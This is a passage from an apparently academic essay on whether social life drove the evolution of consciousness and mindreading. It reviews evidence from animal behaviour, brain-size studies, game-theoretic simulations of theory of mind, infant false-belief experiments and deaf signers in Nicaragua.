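In reply to the challenge from solitary species, Andrews and Miller say they don't think an animal needs companions to be conscious. They think a species on Earth that became solitary would stay conscious because feeling had gained other uses. They also allow that consciousness elsewhere in the universe might have a different history.

They also doubt that many animals are truly solitary. They cite Jervis Bay in Australia, where *Octopus tetricus* has long occupied one site at high density. Trilobites were already gathering about 480 million years ago. Fossils from Morocco show them lined up in the same direction, perhaps because they followed one another's scent or stayed in physical contact as they moved.

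However, animals can crowd together because a place offers food or shelter, as flies do on a dead sheep. Andrews and Miller distinguish living in a group from sociality, which involves attending to what others do. But their definition of sociality also covers occasional meetings between members of a species and regular dealings with other species. By that definition, a solitary octopus is social, and so is almost every animal with a predator. This leaves few possible counterexamples to the hypothesis, which makes it harder to test.

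The dates also pose a problem for the reply that solitary animals inherited feeling from social ancestors. Andrews and Miller put the origin of feeling at about 530 million years ago, but the ancestors of octopuses and vertebrates had probably separated by then. Graziano and Webb date the split between crabs and vertebrates to as much as 650 million years ago, and octopuses are on the crabs' side of that split. If these dates are right and both octopuses and vertebrates feel, then feeling evolved at least twice, and Andrews and Miller would need group life to have favoured it each time. That is possible, since animals in both lineages were becoming faster and less predictable. But both lineages were also evolving bodies that could move away from harm, and had more reasons to do so, which could explain feeling without group life.

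Another option is to drop the claim about feeling and say that only reflective awareness is social. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor distinguish basic arousal and general alertness from reflexive self-consciousness, in which an animal represents its own mindset. They think this ability comes together with the ability to attribute a mindset to others, and that it helps animals plan ahead and learn from one another in complex societies. They see signs of it in how apes manage their reputations. On this view, an octopus could be alert and in pain without representing its own mindset.

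This fits Shea and colleagues' theory that people report their confidence in order to act together. It also agrees with Andrews and Miller, who think self-awareness came late, although they would explain the earlier forms socially too. But it means accepting that the non-social accounts explain the older and more widespread kinds of consciousness.

Orangutans are a useful test of this narrower claim because adults spend much of their time alone. In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, orangutans did almost as well as chimpanzees on theory of mind, so a more solitary life seems to make little difference to how well apes understand others. Fitch and colleagues also list the great apes among the few animals known to recognise themselves in mirrors. But orangutans share ancestors with the more sociable apes, and a young orangutan spends years with its mother. Orangutans can show that a species can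 keep these abilities without living in groups, but not that the abilities evolved without any social life.

Tests of reflective awareness in other species are uncertain too, because simple reward learning may explain the results. Experiments on rats and monkeys complicate that explanation, because disabling part of the front of the brain can change how well an animal's confidence tracks its accuracy without changing the accuracy itself. Heyes and colleagues suggest comparing humans with other animals. If people learn reflective self-monitoring from others, social and self-monitoring abilities should be more closely correlated in humans than the corresponding abilities are in other animals.

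### What made brains large

The social brain hypothesis says that the demands of group life drove the growth of primate brains and intelligence. It turns Humphrey's 1976 argument into something researchers can measure. In 1992, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 36 genera of primates. For each one he calculated *C*, the volume of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, and the relationship with average group size, *N*, was roughly

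log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ *C*

In humans *C* is about 4.1, which gives a group size of about 148. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the idea that people can maintain about 150 relationships. In 2021, Patrik Lindenfors and his colleagues redid the calculation with newer data and methods, and found that one of their estimates was compatible with any group size from 4 to 520.

A more basic weakness is that the correlation doesn't show which came first. Large groups may have favoured better brains, or better brains may have allowed animals to live in larger groups. Something else, such as diet, may also have affected both.

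In 2017, Alex DeCasien and two colleagues compared brain size across more than 140 primate species, taking into account body size and how closely the species were related. Diet predicted brain size, but group size and other measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same weight. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so finding it may take more memory and planning than finding leaves. It is also richer in energy, so it may simply supply the energy a large brain needs. DeCasien and her colleagues studied the whole brain, whereas Dunbar measured the relative size of the neocortex, so his correlation could hold even if group life had little effect on total brain size. Group size is also a crude measure of social demands, since living in a herd of strangers may require less thought than raising young with a partner.

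In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled a female who divides her energy between her brain, reproductive organs and the rest of her body as she grows. Brain tissue uses energy but gives her skills for obtaining more. She may face nature alone, face it with partners, compete against another individual, or compete in a group against another group. The researchers then looked for the mix of these challenges that would produce a brain and body of human size.

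| Challenge | Share in the mix that fitted humans best |
|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% |
| With partners against nature | 30% |
| Group against group | 10% |
| Individual against individual | About 0% |

These figures describe the challenges, and don't mean that cooperation produced 30% of the human brain. In the model, cooperation on its own tends to make brains smaller, because people who can rely on a partner's skills save energy by having smaller brains. The model's results are some evidence against the view that outwitting rivals made humans clever. But they depend on its assumptions about how skills turn into energy, and they concern only brain size, so rivalry could still have changed how the brain works without enlarging it.

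None of this measures awareness. Extra neurons could go to vision, memory or controlling the hands. Brown and Birch point out that the brain does much of its work unconsciously, including early visual processing and posture control. If bees feel anything, a tiny brain is enough for feeling. And if feeling began in the Cambrian, the growth of primate brains hundreds of millions of years later can't explain its origin, whatever caused that growth.

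Brain size is more relevant to reflective awareness, which may have appeared while human brains were growing. If social demands had driven most of that growth, they might also have favoured new ways of representing oneself. González-Forero and Gardner's result weakens the case for this, though a small change in how existing circuits connect might be enough for a new kind of self-model. The growth itself may not have been an adaptation. In a later version of the model, which González-Forero published in 2024, selection didn't directly favour larger brains, which use a lot of energy. They grew as a by-product of selection for the development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovaries, because the same genes affected both.

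## Whether cooperation or competition was selected for

Suppose Nina can predict with 80% accuracy which of two cafés Omar will go to on Friday. If they are friends hoping to meet, each earns 1 when they choose the same café and 0 when they don't. If they are rivals, Nina wins 1 from Omar when they choose the same café, and he wins 1 from her when they don't. Game theorists call the rivals' game matching pennies. The table shows their average earnings per round.

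| | Nina guesses at random | Nina predicts Omar 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Friends** | 0.5 each | 0.8 each |
| **Rivals** | 0 each | 0.6 for Nina, −0.6 for Omar |

Nina uses the same skill in both games, but being easy to predict gains Omar 0.3 per round as her friend and loses him 0.6 as her rival. He therefore does better to keep to his habits when they are friends. When they are rivals, he does better to toss a coin, because that brings her accuracy back down to 50%.

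Selection would also work differently in the two games. Among rivals, mindreaders gain at the expense of the people they read, so their skill should spread. Among friends, both partners gain equally even if only one is a mindreader. Once most people can read others, someone who can't will usually meet a partner who can, and benefit from that partner's skill. Two mindreaders may even miss each other if each goes to the other's usual café.

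### Simulated mindreaders

Researchers have simulated such games with programs that differ in how many steps they reason. A level-0 player expects others to do what they have usually done, so if Omar usually goes to the Star, Nina expects him there again. A level-1 player works out what a level-0 player would expect of it, so Nina asks where Omar expects her to go. A level-2 player allows for others who reason at level 1, so Nina asks where Omar thinks she expects him to go.

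*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) tested the Machiavellian account of intelligence by having programs with different levels of theory of mind play rock-paper-scissors, two five-option versions of it, and a bidding game. Players at levels 1 and 2 clearly beat those one level below them, but level 3 added little and level 4 almost nothing. When a level-2 player couldn't predict a level-3 opponent, it lost confidence in its predictions and returned to simpler play, then started predicting again. These changes made the level-2 player hard for its opponent to predict.

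Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, compared competition with cooperation. Their competitive game was matching pennies. In their cooperative game, both players wanted to make the same choice, but each preferred a different one, like friends who want to meet but have different favourite cafés. They had players of levels 0 to 4 play repeatedly, then simulated evolution by making the more successful types more common. In the competitive game, the levels died out in order, starting with level 0, until only level 4 remained. In the cooperative game, level 0 died out and the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2.

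Pairs of level-1 players did badly in the cooperative game, much as Nina and Omar do when each goes to the other's café. Pairs of level-2 players did well because one came to treat its partner as level 0 while the other treated its partner as level 1. Both beliefs were mistaken, but because they differed, the players made compatible choices.

When Devaine and colleagues mixed the two games, the result changed from the competitive one to the cooperative one once cooperative encounters were common enough. The longer the players interacted, the fewer cooperative encounters this took.

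People seem to reason only a few steps ahead. Devaine and colleagues cite an estimate, based on games played only once, that about 20% of people reason at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. This looks more like their cooperative result than their competitive one. But their model had no penalty for extra levels, so even a slight advantage was enough for level 4 to take over. If deeper reasoning takes time or brain tissue, the small gains that de Weerd and colleagues found beyond level 2 might not be worth having. Competition could then produce the same limit as cooperation, so the limit is poor evidence for either.

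### Cooperation can reward mindreading too

*Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by the same Groningen team, studies a purely cooperative task. Two players each have a token in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Only the sender knows where both tokens should end up, and it can tell the receiver only by the route it moves its own token. The table shows the average number of failed rounds before a pair could communicate every goal.

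| | Level-0 receiver | Level-1 receiver | Level-2 receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level-0 sender** | 771 | 49 | 290 |
| **Level-1 sender** | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| **Level-2 sender** | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Pairs without mindreading kept misunderstanding each other. If the receiver wrongly moved to tile 6, the sender concluded that the same route would send the receiver there next time, while the receiver concluded that the route meant any tile except 6. A level-1 receiver avoided most of these failures by asking why the sender would have chosen that route. But pairs did worse when both the sender and receiver were level-1 than when only the receiver could mindread.

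Cooperation can reward deeper mindreading when partners share a sense of which signals are natural. Human senders tend to move their token over the receiver's target first. When the programs preferred such routes, a level-2 sender and a level-1 receiver understood each other every time.

Much of life mixes cooperation with competition, as when two buyers want the same house. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), two players offered to trade coloured chips with a third, who accepted the better offer or neither. When both bidders were level 0 and the game never changed, each gained an average of 15.0 points from trade and the third player gained 21.4. When both were level 2, the bidders gained 14.4 each and the third player 28.1. Mindreading helped each bidder compete, but when both had it, the benefit went to the third player. Level-2 bidders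 offered more only when they expected their rival to make a good offer, so they weren't being generous.

Mindreading was far more useful when the board changed every round. Level-0 bidders then had nothing to learn from and earned no points, while a level-1 player bidding against a level-0 bidder earned 22. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that competition usually rewards mindreading more than cooperation does because rivals try to be unpredictable and partners try to be predictable. But here the boards were unpredictable, rather than the players, so some of the pressure for mindreading could have come from a changing environment in which people had to deal with each other.

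Another mixed game has a pot of money that doubles each time a player leaves it alone. Two players take turns, and either can end the game by taking 80% of the pot. A perfectly logical player takes the money at once, because the last player would take it, so the one before should take it first, and so on back to the start. Real people usually wait until between a third and two-thirds of the way through. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, simulated players who reasoned about each other and sometimes made mistakes. Mindreading evolved, along with excessive optimism about how long others would wait. When the pot stayed constant, selection favoured players who reasoned little or not at all. The prospect of a larger pot for both players therefore favoured mindreading, even though each player used mindreading to take the money just before the other did.

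### Chimpanzees in competition

Chimpanzees seem to read others best when they are competing for food. In experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2000 and 2001, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across a room containing two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. When the researchers opened the doors, subordinates preferred the piece that only they could see. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment*, some subordinates waited until the dominant had left or looked away, and others greeted it or offered it sex, apparently to distract it.

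A subordinate might just have gone wherever the dominant wasn't going. *Gaze following* explains that the researchers sometimes released the subordinate first to rule this out. Chimpanzees might also avoid any food that a dominant has looked at, without understanding what the dominant knows. Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues tested this with a game that *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had watched a researcher put food in one bucket, but only the subject had seen food go into another. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, subjects avoided the bucket that both knew about, as if they had worked out that it would now be empty. They did this only when they chose second, so they weren't just avoiding food that a competitor had seen.

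In 2002, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the original experiment and found no reliable preference for the hidden food. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference again in 2007, and thought the arrangement of the cages and food explained the conflicting results.

Chimpanzees usually do much worse when a human tries to help them by pointing to a container with food in it than when they compete for food. Some researchers have concluded that chimpanzees mindread better in competition, which would suggest that competition shaped the ability. However, pointing tasks also differ from the food contests in other ways. The helper is a human, and chimpanzees rarely tell each other where food is, so they may not expect help.

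*Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* offers a simpler explanation, that chimpanzees looking for food tend to ignore anyone who isn't a rival. The researchers either pointed while calling a chimpanzee's name and making food grunts, pointed silently, or looked and grunted without pointing. Chimpanzees followed the pointing when the researchers had caught their attention, so their earlier failures may have come more from not noticing the pointing than from being unable to understand it.

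A fairer comparison would change only whether the players' interests match. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* came close to this, using almost the same two games as Nina and Omar's. In one, a pair earned rewards by making matching choices. In the other, the subject earned a reward only by choosing differently from a partner who was trying to match. Subjects could choose in or out of the partner's view. Apes and children chose in view of the partner more often with cooperators than with competitors, which suggests that apes can use what they know about others' perceptions both to cooperate and to compete.

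These results make it likely that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could track what others saw, long before humans hunted in partnerships. They don't show whether selection favoured the ability for cooperation or for competition, and that ancestor may have cooperated more or less than living chimpanzees do.

### Reading people without caring about them

Mindreading doesn't give anyone a reason to be kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores higher by betraying the other, whatever the other does, Devaine and colleagues found that their players betrayed each other at every level of mindreading. This is unsurprising, since a player who correctly predicts that her partner will cooperate has learned only that she can exploit him.

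The same separation appears in people. *In Others' Shoes*, a study of individual differences, distinguishes empathy, or sharing others' emotions, from the ability to understand them. Psychopathy, a pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, suggests that someone can have much of this understanding but little empathy. In 2003, Rebecca Richell, James Blair and their colleagues showed prisoners photographs of people's eyes and asked them to choose the word that best described each person's state of mind. Prisoners with psychopathy did as well as those without it. The test is narrow, and some later studies have found small deficits on other tests, but people who seem to care little about others can evidently read them fairly well.

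A 2018 experiment by Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers is closer to Graziano's claim about sociopaths. Prisoners counted dots on the walls of a pictured room in which a cartoon figure faced one wall. People usually take longer to say how many dots they can see if the figure can see a different number, as if they can't help registering its view. Prisoners who scored high for psychopathy slowed down less. When the researchers asked what the figure could see, they answered as well as the other prisoners. This fits Graziano's suggestion that such people know that others have minds but don't perceive it automatically.

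However, the figure may have slowed people down by drawing their attention to one side, as an arrow would. The result also doesn't show that automatic perception makes people care, because a man who doesn't care what others see could stop noticing it.

### Adding a motive

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built players that have a motive to cooperate as well as the skill of mindreading. Each counts another player's earnings as if they were its own, multiplied by the probability that the other player has the same motive. Suppose a player can give up 1 so that a stranger receives 3. If it thinks the stranger is like itself with probability *p*, it gives when

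3*p* > 1, which means *p* > 1/3

Players start with *p* at a half, so they begin by giving, then learn from how others behave. Mindreading matters because a refusal to give is ambiguous. If Alice keeps her money after Bob kept his, she may be selfish, or a cooperator who thinks Bob is selfish. To judge her fairly, Bob has to consider what she believes about him.

In simulated evolution against selfish players and players who were generous to everyone, these conditional cooperators took over if players interacted or observed each other often enough and didn't make too many mistakes. They also beat established strategies across most versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. So mindreading can help cooperation spread. But the designers gave the players their concern for others at the start, and the players used mindreading only to decide whom to be concerned about. A selfish player could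 use the same inferences to find and exploit players who are generous to everyone.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their player a "parochial cooperator" because it cares only about players it takes to be like itself. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles had proposed in 2007 that human generosity evolved together with hostility to outsiders. In their model, people were either generous or selfish towards their own group, and either hostile or tolerant towards other groups. Generous people helped their group at a loss to themselves, and tolerant people gained from trading with outsiders. Only people who were both generous and hostile fought in wars and risked dying in them.

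In Choi and Bowles's simulations, fighters did worse than selfish, tolerant members of their own group, who avoided the danger and gained from trade. But groups with more fighters tended to win wars, and the winners' descendants replaced the losers. Choi and Bowles found that neither generosity nor hostility would have spread alone under the conditions they thought early humans faced, but that the two could spread together. The simulated populations tended to be either mostly selfish and tolerant, with little war, or mostly generous and hostile, with frequent war.

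The model depends on wars being frequent and deadly enough to outweigh the fighters' losses, and archaeologists disagree about how common war was before farming. The people in the model cannot mindread, so it explains only the motive. If the model is right, selection may have favoured cooperation and competition together, because people cooperated within their groups to compete with other groups.

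### What would favour one answer

One kind of evidence would be a feature that helps people cooperate but puts them at a disadvantage when they compete, or the reverse. Cooperation should favour people who are easy to read, as Omar benefits from being when he wants to meet Nina. Blushing and the whites of the eyes may have evolved for this, though later research has questioned whether human eyes are much easier to follow than those of other apes. Competition should favour people who can hide their intentions, and humans can keep a straight face. If Trivers is right, they can even hide their motives from themselves. Humans seem to have both kinds of feature, as one would expect if they had to deal with both partners and rivals.

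Devaine and colleagues suggest comparing species. Their model could predict how deeply a species mindreads from how often its members cooperate and how long they interact. If deep mindreading occurred mainly in competitive species, that would support the Machiavellian account. But the test would need reliable measures of mindreading in many species, and researchers still disagree about how to measure it in chimpanzees.

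The evidence better supports the view that mindreading was selected for both cooperation and competition than for either alone. Simple mindreading was advantageous in nearly every kind of repeated game that these researchers simulated, and apes seem able to use it with partners and against rivals. This evidence doesn't measure how much each use contributed, so they may not have mattered equally.

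The case for cooperation is stronger for concern about others, because Tomasello's account of interdependence and Choi and Bowles's account of war both explain why helping certain people would be advantageous. Neither explanation requires a self-model. A level-2 player does need a kind of self-model, since it has to represent how it looks to the other player, but a bluffing poker player needs this as much as a hunting partner does. So even if social life favoured a richer self-model, as step 2 holds, the conclusion in step 3 that the benefit lay in cooperation is too strong.

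## Whether mindreading is inherited or learned from others

Most of the theories so far treat mindreading as inherited. But a skill can also spread through teaching. Children all over the world learn to read print, although writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a reading system into the brain.

Nativists think mindreading evolved because humans had to deal with one another, and that it matures early in nearly every child with little teaching, as walking does. In 2014, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued that it is more like reading print. They accepted that infants inherit mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about what people will do, which they called implicit mindreading. But they thought children learn explicit mindreading, which people do deliberately and can put into words, from adults who talk to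 them about what people think and want. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes argued that the genetic differences between humans and other apes are much simpler than an inborn capacity for mindreading: a more tolerant temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater powers of learning and memory.

In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob identify the claims behind the comparison between mindreading and reading print. One is that mindreading varies between cultures as much as literacy does. Another is that a specialised brain area need not be inherited, since people who learn to read develop one for print. If that is right, the patch of the temporoparietal junction that responds when people judge what others are aware of could result from practice.

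According to BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, nativists struggle to explain why mindreading varies between cultures and why people so often get it wrong. The cultural account easily explains both, but it has more trouble than nativism explaining why people everywhere seem to mindread to some extent.

### What infants expect

The usual test of explicit mindreading is the false-belief task. A girl puts her ball in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to say where the girl will look when she comes back. A child who considers only where the ball is will say the box. To say the basket, the child has to represent a belief that differs from the facts. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* reports that children usually pass at four to five, or at three with easier versions.

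Nativists think younger children understand false beliefs but can't yet cope with the question. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman searched in the right place for a toy that she hadn't seen move, as if they had expected her to search in the wrong one. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked ahead to where a person would mistakenly search.

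Later attempts to repeat these findings often failed. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), in which Southgate and Csibra took part, found that the method didn't reliably make two-year-olds look ahead, so it couldn't test their understanding of beliefs. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found that 18-month-olds seemed to have no clear expectation about what someone with a false belief would do. They pointed out that a child could pass some infant tests by tracking only whether a person knows something, without representing what the person falsely believes.

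Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) called for laboratories to settle the matter together. The largest result so far comes from such a project, ManyBabies 2, and appears in a preprint, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025). The project tested the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. In 37 laboratories, 521 children aged 18 to 27 months watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a tunnel with two exits, each leading to a box. The mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other while the bear either watched or was away. The researchers measured which exit the children watched when the bear entered the tunnel. They also tested 703 adults.

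The table shows the share of time viewers spent looking at the exit on the mouse's side, calculated from the researchers' statistical model. A viewer with no expectation would average 50%.

| | Bear saw where the mouse went | Bear didn't see |
|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 58% | 38% |
| **Toddlers** | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as though they were keeping track of what the bear knew. Toddlers expected the bear to find the mouse in both cases, and more strongly when the bear could not have known where it was. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults often glanced back at the bear if it was there to see, but toddlers mostly kept watching the mouse. Toddlers may therefore have understood that seeing matters but missed what the bear saw. The film was also more complicated than the warm-up films, in which toddlers correctly predicted where the bear would go. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical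 and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes a fuller account of the results.

Other research gives more support to the idea that infants can mindread. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed 118 children of about 15 months a character who wanted a toy, and others who opened boxes that might contain it. The toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that held the toy if the others had seen it move, but the one who opened the box where it used to be if the others hadn't seen it move. They seemed to be judging what each character meant to do, but they might instead have followed a simpler rule, that people go back to where they last saw a thing.

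Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose a compromise. They think infants can respond appropriately to a mistaken person while interacting with them, but that children cannot step back and say that someone's belief is false until preschool age. This would leave room for both an early ability and a later, partly taught one.

Great apes are useful here because nobody teaches them about minds. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person in an ape costume hid from a man by entering one of two haystacks, then left while the man was out of sight. When the man came back with a stick, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the costumed figure. If they were taking his false belief into account, that much mindreading requires neither language nor teaching. However, the experiment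 measured where the apes looked before the man acted, a kind of measure that has proved unreliable in toddlers. Heyes could also class the result as implicit mindreading.

### Families, twins and cultures

If children learn explicit mindreading from talk, those who hear more talk about minds should learn it sooner. A 2002 study by Ted Ruffman and his colleagues followed 82 mothers and their children for a year. Mothers who used more words such as "think" and "want" when describing pictures had children who later did better on mindreading tests, but children's earlier scores didn't predict how their mothers would talk later. This makes it less likely that mothers were just responding to perceptive children. It doesn't rule out shared genes, because a mother who is interested in people may talk more about minds and also pass on that interest genetically.

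Twin studies can help separate the effects of genes and environment, since identical twins share more of their genes than fraternal twins do. A 1999 study of 119 pairs of three-year-olds, which Claire Hughes worked on, attributed about two-thirds of the differences in mindreading to genes. In 2005, Hughes and her colleagues tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds and found that environment explained most of the variation. The larger study is better evidence, and it fits the cultural account. But twin studies show why people differ in an ability, not where the ability comes from. For example, people inherit the tendency to grow two legs, but most differences in the number of legs are due to accidents and surgery.

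Comparisons between cultures are also consistent with both views. In 2008, David Liu and his colleagues combined many studies of Chinese and North American children. Performance improved along a similar course in both regions, but the age at which children began to pass varied by two years or more between communities. In Samoa, where people often consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, a 2013 study of more than 300 children found that most failed until they were about eight. An earlier comparison of five countries, including Samoa, had found that most children passed at around five, so the testing method also matters. Mindreading still varies less than literacy, since whole societies have had no writing.

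### Deaf people without a shared language

A school for special education in Managua, Nicaragua, grew rapidly in the late 1970s and early 1980s and brought together deaf children who had no common language. They invented a sign language that at first had few signs for thoughts, and younger children who joined later made it richer. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested eight of the original signers and ten of the later ones in 2001, and again two years later.

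The test used almost no language. In an example that Scientific American describes, pictures showed two boys putting a toy under a bed. One left, and the other moved the toy. Participants finished the story by choosing a picture of the first boy looking either under the bed or in the toy's new place. Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and did not show an understanding of false beliefs. Those whose language developed over the two years also improved on the test. They were already adults and had dealt with people all their lives, so Pyers and Senghas conclude that language contributes something that age and social experience don't.

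Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four Nicaraguan homesigners, deaf adults who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated through gestures they had invented at home. Participants first made two mistakes. They picked the plate with the most biscuits, but all four were fake, and they matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes, but found a key inside. Then a newcomer arrived, and they earned money by predicting his choices. The table shows how many predicted that he would make the same mistakes.

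| Group | Fake biscuits | Key in the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Rather than guessing, the homesigners who failed predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real biscuits and match the matchbox with the padlock, as someone who knew the truth would. They also had no trouble saying what a person across the table could see, or what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) tested 35 deaf children and young people in Peru, and 34 passed the photograph task, whatever their experience of language.

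Four homesigners are too few for a firm conclusion. Deaf people also often find that hearing people know things they don't, so a homesigner may have assumed that the hearing newcomer knew about the trick. The Spanish speakers' results are harder to explain, because they had a full language from birth, yet at least half of them failed each task. Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling and regular contact with unfamiliar people may matter. More time doesn't always help either, since five of the six signers had taken the same kind of test ten years earlier and hadn't improved.

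Language could help with mindreading by giving people sentences that describe a belief separately from the facts. For example, "Ana thinks that the shop is open" can be true when the shop is shut. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children who understood such sentences better, and had larger vocabularies, did better on false-belief tasks even when the tasks needed hardly any words. But *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age they learned to sign predicted mindreading. The reviewers suspect that written tests put some participants at a disadvantage.

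This evidence doesn't prove that people are taught mindreading, because an inherited ability may also need the right input. Kittens reared in the dark don't develop normal sight, even though cats don't teach their kittens to see. Conversation might support an inherited ability in a similar way. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* also warns against treating one test as the whole of mindreading. The homesigners got on well with family and strangers, without the social difficulties that a general inability to understand people would cause.

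### Does self-knowledge come first?

Gagne and Coppola's experiment also tests Humphrey's idea of an inner eye, which holds that people understand others through their own experience. The homesigners had made the newcomer's mistakes themselves minutes earlier, but this didn't help them. Young children have similar trouble reporting their own past mistakes. A three-year-old who opens a sweet packet and finds pencils will often say "pencils" when asked what she thought was in it beforehand. In 2001, Henry Wellman and his colleagues combined 178 studies of false belief and found that children were no better at reporting their own earlier mistakes than at predicting other people's.

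Carruthers's theory that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use on others would explain this, and also why people confidently give wrong reasons for their own behaviour. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, and then praised its knit or its sheerness. But a shopper can be wrong about what caused her choice and still know directly which pair she prefers.

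The children found it equally hard to read their own minds and other people's, so their results don't show whether people evolved to read other people's minds before their own. Heyes could also explain the equal difficulty, since a child who learns what "think" means can apply it to herself and to her brother at the same time.

Some evidence does favour the view that mindreading starts with oneself. Zimmer notes that children use words for their own mental states before they use them for other people's, though young children also have more reason to announce what they want than what someone else wants. A 2019 study of apes by Kano and his colleagues provides better evidence. Some apes had experience of an opaque barrier, and others of one that looked the same from a distance but was transparent close up. The apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while an object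 moved. Only those that knew the barrier as opaque anticipated his actions as if he had missed the move. Nothing in the film distinguished the two cases, so they must have drawn on their own experience.

The apes and the homesigners may differ because they faced different problems. Seeing or not seeing through a barrier is a simpler state than having a false belief, and animals may be able to generalise from it without any notion of false belief.

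The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz gives other people a larger role, arguing that children first perceive others as agents with wishes and intentions, and come to regard themselves as agents because others treat them that way. For example, when a baby waves her arms near a toy duck, her father might wave back and say, "You want the duck, don't you?" From his response, she learns to see herself as someone who wants things. On this theory, the self that people describe depends on their community's social practices, so different practices would produce a different kind of self. The theory can't explain every kind of self-model, though, because a baby who reaches for the duck is already using information about her own arm.

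### Everett's cheetah

Everett (2015), in *Other Minds and the Origins of Consciousness*, begins by imagining a cheetah creeping up on a gazelle. A cheetah that can represent what the gazelle sees, and so judge whether another metre would give it away, will eat more often than one that relies on instinct. A gazelle benefits from the same ability. Over generations, both species get better at representing how things look to another animal.

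Everett next claims that this ability brings with it the ability to represent how things look to oneself. People use this second ability when they learn to draw. Beginners tend to flatten the top of the head because they draw the parts of a face that matter to them, and they improve by attending to the shapes they actually see. Everett identifies consciousness with the ability to represent one's own perceptions as perceptions. In his view, consciousness does little for a solitary animal, and private introspection is a by-product of understanding others.

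Everett thinks mindreading became more useful once creatures cooperated. If one person looks at a tin can from above and another looks from the side, the first sees a circle and the second sees a rectangle. If each can treat what he sees as only how the can looks to him, they can compare their views and work out that it is a cylinder. Wolves surrounding an elk might combine their points of view too, and parents who can imagine how things seem to a child are better at looking after her. Everett suspects that empathy and cooperation developed together, out of an ability that began in competition.

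The weak point is the link between working out what another animal can see and representing one's own perceptions. A hunting robot could calculate whether its prey had a clear line of sight to it without representing how anything looked to itself. Everett accepts that a cheetah could do a crude version of this without being conscious, so he needs to explain why it would have to represent its own perceptions to do it better. His definition of consciousness is also demanding. If a pain is conscious only in an animal that can represent it as its own perception, then a human baby or an octopus grooming a wound may feel nothing.

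### What natural selection would have favoured

These accounts affect step 2, the claim that natural selection favoured the self-model because it helped its owners deal with others. For Everett, and on an evolutionary reading of Carruthers, selection favoured the ability to model others, and the ability to represent one's own mind came with it. Social life would still explain why people have a self-model, even if knowing themselves gave their ancestors no advantage.

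If Heyes is right, natural selection favoured good learners and companions who tolerated one another, and explicit mindreading spread because people taught it. Talking about minds may have helped some communities prosper, or their neighbours may have copied them. Step 2 would then be wrong about the self-model that people put into words, unless it also covers the selection of customs. It could still be right about simpler abilities that humans share with other apes. Both views could also be partly right. Once every child needed to learn mindreading, children who learned it easily would have had an advantage, and genes that made it easier could have spread.

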